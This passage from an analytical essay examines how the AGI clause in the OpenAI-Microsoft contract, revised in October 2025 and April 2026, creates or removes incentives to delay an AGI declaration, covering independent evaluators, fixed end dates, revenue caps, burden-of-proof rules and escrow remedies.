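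Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which the nonprofit research laboratory gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. An undeclared AGI would most likely be an internal-only model, at least at first, so Transluce could have evidence of AGI and be unable to tell the public.

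Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit. If a similar report showed that a system met an agreed definition of AGI, the directors could no longer say that executives had kept the evidence from them. The report would also give someone who accused OpenAI of delay a date to measure from, if she could get a copy. But it would go to the same people she suspected. The committee also had only four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff when Whitmer discussed it with 80,000 Hours.

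### The power to open a review

None of these evaluators can start an investigation that the company does not want, and neither could the 2025 panel. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR will choose its own priorities at OpenAI, but only for one training run and within the access the two have agreed. A company can therefore avoid an awkward finding by not inviting anyone to investigate.

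A contract could solve this by requiring the panel to examine the company's best internal model every six months, whether or not the company had declared AGI. It could also let a set number of the company's researchers request a review, since they would usually be the first to know that a model was AGI. Either rule would have let the panel find an AGI that OpenAI's board had not declared.

Giving the decision to a panel without a stake raises the risk of false alarms. Suppose the panel has a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring AGI at each review. Over ten reviews in five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Microsoft would not have accepted that risk, because a single mistake could have ended its revenue share.

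The companies could require the panel to find AGI at two reviews in a row. If the errors were independent, this would cut the chance of a false alarm over the five years to about 2 percent. But the same experts using the same tests would tend to repeat their mistakes, so the real figure would be higher. The second review would also delay every correct finding by six months, during which Microsoft would keep collecting its share of OpenAI's revenue.

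## Limiting what a delay can gain

Another way to discourage deliberate delay is to leave the decision with OpenAI's board and reduce what anyone gains from the timing of that decision. If Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until the end of 2032 whether or not they are AGI, the board can't extend that right by waiting a year to declare AGI. The companies moved towards this approach in October 2025 and went further in April 2026. The table shows when each of Microsoft's rights ends under each version of the contract.

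| Microsoft's right | Earlier terms | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and products | 2030, but AGI itself excluded | End of 2032, even after AGI | End of 2032 |
| Research IP | No separate date disclosed | Verified AGI or end of 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Exclusivity | AGI | AGI | Ended in April 2026 |
| Revenue share from OpenAI | AGI, at least for sales of the AGI system | Verified AGI | End of 2030, or earlier if payments reach a cap |

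The earlier terms are partly a reconstruction. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* gives the 2030 date and describes a declaration by OpenAI's board as the only risk to Microsoft's access before then. The revenue share entry is inferred from OpenAI's old statement, quoted by Fortune in 2024, that its commercial terms with Microsoft did not cover AGI. The revenue share was presumably one of those terms.

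### The time limits of October 2025

The October agreement reduced the value of delay most for models and products. Suppose OpenAI built AGI in January 2028 and its board waited until January 2029 to declare it. Under the earlier terms, the delay would have given Microsoft another year of access to OpenAI's most valuable product, but under the October terms Microsoft would have gained no extra access because its licence covered both years anyway.

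OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights would include models built after AGI, on the condition of "appropriate safety guardrails", but did not define these or say who would judge them. OpenAI might therefore still have been able to withhold a powerful model by arguing that Microsoft's safeguards were inadequate. The companies would then have argued about safety instead of the definition of AGI, with much the same money at stake.

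Microsoft's rights to research IP also had a final date, though AGI could end them sooner. At the time of the announcement, a delay could extend Microsoft's access by at most about five years and two months, and this maximum shrank every month. By January 2030, even an indefinite delay by the board could have given Microsoft only one more year.

Losing research IP would also have hurt Microsoft less than it might seem, because OpenAI's definition of the term excluded its models' architecture, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning them. After AGI, Microsoft would have kept what it needed to run and sell a released model, but lost the confidential methods that could help it build the next one.

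Internal-only models were an important exception because they counted as research IP. Once the expert panel verified AGI, OpenAI could have kept its best system internal and refused to share it. The 2032 date would have protected Microsoft's access only to what OpenAI released. If OpenAI's first AGI was an internal model, a late declaration could therefore still have been worth a great deal to Microsoft.

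### The limit on Microsoft's computing power

The October agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models had to stay within compute thresholds, which are limits on the computing power behind a model. OpenAI didn't want Microsoft to overtake it by using its methods with more computing power.

This limit was one of the few terms that would have made a delay bad for Microsoft. The companies didn't publish the thresholds. They were well above the leading systems of the time, but training runs grow quickly. If the limit was ten times the size of the largest run in October 2025, and the largest runs quadrupled every year, Microsoft would have reached it after about 20 months. Any further delay in declaring AGI would then have held Microsoft back.

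OpenAI would have gained from the same delay, because Microsoft, a competitor, would have stayed under the limit for longer. The gain was probably small, since Microsoft could escape the limit by building models without OpenAI's technology. OpenAI had much more to gain from ending the revenue share.

### Why exclusivity and payments still turned on AGI

The companies did not explain why they left exclusivity and the revenue share dependent on AGI. The clause's original purpose provides a good reason for exclusivity. If Microsoft had kept its exclusive rights after AGI, OpenAI could not have offered the system to other companies on the same terms. Ending exclusivity at AGI allowed Microsoft to sell AGI, but not to be the only seller.

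Exclusivity was also worth a lot to Microsoft. In February 2026, when Amazon announced its investment, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that Microsoft's Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models. A stateless service handles each request from a developer's program without remembering earlier ones. Even stateless requests that came through OpenAI's partnership with Amazon had to run on Azure.

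The revenue share probably stayed dependent on AGI because OpenAI wanted to keep a way to end it. The companies agreed to spread the payments over a longer period, but the only end point they announced was verified AGI. They also confirmed in February that the share included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so OpenAI could not avoid it by selling through Amazon. The reward for getting AGI verified also grew with OpenAI's sales, and would have reached $12 billion a year on sales of $60 billion.

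The October agreement was close to the opposite of what would have served the public. OpenAI had asked for the clause so that AGI would stay out of a commercial licence, but the agreement included AGI in the licence until 2032 and left billions of dollars in payments dependent on when somebody recognised it. The companies could instead have ended Microsoft's access at AGI and continued the payments until a fixed date. Microsoft would still have preferred a late declaration, but OpenAI would have had less reason to make an early one. Microsoft would probably have refused, since continued access was its main aim in the negotiations.

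### The amendment of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 the companies removed the AGI condition from their revenue share as well. Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but OpenAI could now license the same technology to others and sell its products through any cloud provider. Most new products would still appear on Azure first.

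The companies did not mention AGI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called the phrase about technology progress "an apparent reference" to the AGI clause, and Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) took the phrase to mean that the clause was gone.

The announcement also left out research IP, the compute thresholds and the expert panel, but terms that the companies didn't mention may have survived because this was an amendment. If the October rule for research IP is still in force, Microsoft could lose OpenAI's research methods when a panel verifies AGI, and would gain a little from a delay until 2030. Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger suggests that the rule is gone, but he was answering a question at a press briefing and may not have had research IP in mind.

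Revenue-share payments are capped at a total of $38 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US$38 billion*, which carried a Reuters account of a report by The Information. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure. If the cap counts only payments made after the amendment, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion in sales at a rate of 20 percent. Whether or not anyone declares AGI, OpenAI would stop paying once it reached the cap, even in 2028, while with lower sales it would pay 20 percent until the end of 2030 and might never reach the cap.

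The companies seem to have solved the problem of delay more or less by accident. OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would violate their contract, prompted the negotiations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information. Microsoft had been paying OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through Azure. According to Bloomberg, Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for no longer having to make those payments. The companies said in their statement that they wanted "flexibility, certainty and a focus on delivering the benefits of AI broadly", and did not mention any temptation to mistime a declaration.

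### The case for fixed dates

Fixed dates remove the reward for timing a declaration because anyone can check a date. Under the April terms, declaring AGI ends neither the payments nor the licence, so OpenAI's yearly gain from declaring falls to zero in the payoff model. OpenAI also can't get a better contract by threatening to declare AGI.

Certainty has ordinary business value too. OpenAI was preparing to list its stock, and investors would have struggled to value a company whose largest partner might be entitled to a fifth of its sales. The Standard reports that the cap could help OpenAI make a stronger long-term case to investors. Microsoft could also plan with more confidence. In its annual report for the year to June 2026 (*Form 10-K*, 2026), Microsoft told shareholders that it "will continue to receive revenue-sharing payments" and attached no condition about AGI to that sentence.

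Microsoft may have found it easy to accept a cap because it earned money from OpenAI in other ways. Foley reports that Microsoft had $625 billion of undelivered cloud orders and that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of them. That is about $281 billion, more than seven times the reported cap. The comparison overstates the relative value of the orders, since Microsoft has to build and run data centres to fulfil them, while a revenue share costs it almost nothing. Even so, Microsoft's largest source of income from OpenAI apparently did not depend on AGI.

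A fixed end date for revenue sharing can give OpenAI a reason to postpone sales, depending on how the contract counts them. If OpenAI hasn't reached the cap by December 2030, a $10 billion sale that month would cost it $2 billion in revenue share, while the same sale in January 2031 might cost it nothing. But an auditor can check the date on an invoice much more easily than a court can decide when a model became AGI.

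### What the fixed dates gave up

The original AGI clause was meant to keep AGI out of commercial hands, and it gave the nonprofit's board a way to take AGI back from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, joked about the board paying its investors their capped return, parting ways with them and going back to running OpenAI for humanity. The April terms don't keep AGI out of commercial hands. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can sell it for the next four years.

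Most of this loss dates from October 2025, when Microsoft's licence first extended past AGI. The April amendment arguably helped in one respect, because OpenAI no longer has to wait for AGI before offering its technology through Microsoft's competitors. A government or a charity could also get access without going through Azure. But wider sales are a different safeguard from the one OpenAI promised in 2019. If the nonprofit's directors decide that a system is too dangerous or too important for anyone to sell, a non-exclusive licence doesn't help them take it back from Microsoft.

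How much the loss matters depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2033, Microsoft's licence will have expired and OpenAI can withhold the system as it originally intended. If it arrives earlier, the remaining years of the licence could include the period when control over AGI matters most.

Removing the reward for timing a declaration also removed a commercial reason to find out whether OpenAI has AGI. When billions of dollars depended on the answer, each company had a reason to collect evidence and to question the other's. Now the board can leave the question undecided without consequence under the contract. Executives may speak more honestly about AGI, but the public may never get a formal answer.

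It is hard to write a clause that withholds AGI from Microsoft without giving Microsoft some reason to want the declaration delayed. The companies can weaken that incentive by taking away less. They could safely have made the payments independent of the declaration, since the payments had little to do with who should govern AGI. Access is more difficult, because withholding it was the purpose of the clause.

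### Reversing the burden of proof

Some AI companies' safety policies call for stricter protections even when it is uncertain whether a model needs them, which makes doubt less useful to the company that has to decide. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, although it had not established that the model required them. Unlike with its earlier models, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related help while it continued testing. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was.

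A company that needs safeguards only after someone proves its model is dangerous can save money by not running the decisive test. Requiring safeguards until the company shows that the model falls short of the threshold removes that saving, because it shifts the burden of proof to the company. The rule therefore discourages slow testing, which is one of the hardest kinds of delay to prove.

A contract could have a similar rule that ended Microsoft's rights once nobody could rule out that OpenAI had AGI. If OpenAI had to show that its own model fell short of AGI, it would have a reason to test the model poorly, because failing to show this would end Microsoft's rights. The burden of proof would have to fall on Microsoft instead, since it gains from delay, and Microsoft would need access to OpenAI's internal models to meet it. A neutral panel could then judge the evidence.

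The rule would also need a better definition of AGI. Anthropic was asking about one kind of help for one kind of person, which researchers can test. Ruling out that a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work" requires comparing it with people across much of the economy. GPT-6 Astra was probably not AGI under the 2019 definition, but a reversed burden would have required more certainty than that, and Microsoft might have lost its rights over a model that most experts did not consider AGI.

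The larger difficulty is that mistakes have different costs in a contract. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost an AI company $50 million, while failing to protect a dangerous model would cause $5 billion of harm. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. The safeguards are worth having if the expected harm they prevent is greater than the expected waste:

p × $5 billion > (1 − p) × $50 million

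This is true whenever p is above about 1 percent, so it makes sense to act on a small doubt. Now suppose the question is whether OpenAI owes Microsoft $4 billion of revenue share for a particular year. A wrong decision either way deprives one company of $4 billion it should have had, so the same calculation gives a threshold of 50 percent, roughly the ordinary standard in a civil court. A lower threshold would make sense only if a late declaration also harmed people outside the contract. If that harm came to another $8 billion, the threshold would fall to 25 percent.

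The companies could make a low threshold fairer by making its effects temporary. Once Microsoft could no longer rule out AGI, OpenAI would pay the revenue share into escrow until the panel reached a decision. The money would go to Microsoft, with interest, if the system turned out not to be AGI, and back to OpenAI if it was. Microsoft would gain nothing by dragging out the process, and a false alarm would do little more than delay its payment.

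A contract could also require Microsoft to refund, with interest, whatever it had collected since the system first met the definition. Alexion similarly owed interest on its late milestone payment, but its contract had precise criteria and a dated clinical trial. For AGI, the companies would have to agree on when a model first met the definition, which might be even harder than agreeing that it had.

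These remedies work for money because one company can hold it or pay it back. They work much less well for access to the models. Microsoft could hardly switch off the OpenAI models in Copilot, its AI assistant, while experts spent six months deciding whether the models were AGI. If the experts decided they were not, Microsoft would get its licence back, but many of its customers would already have gone to Google.
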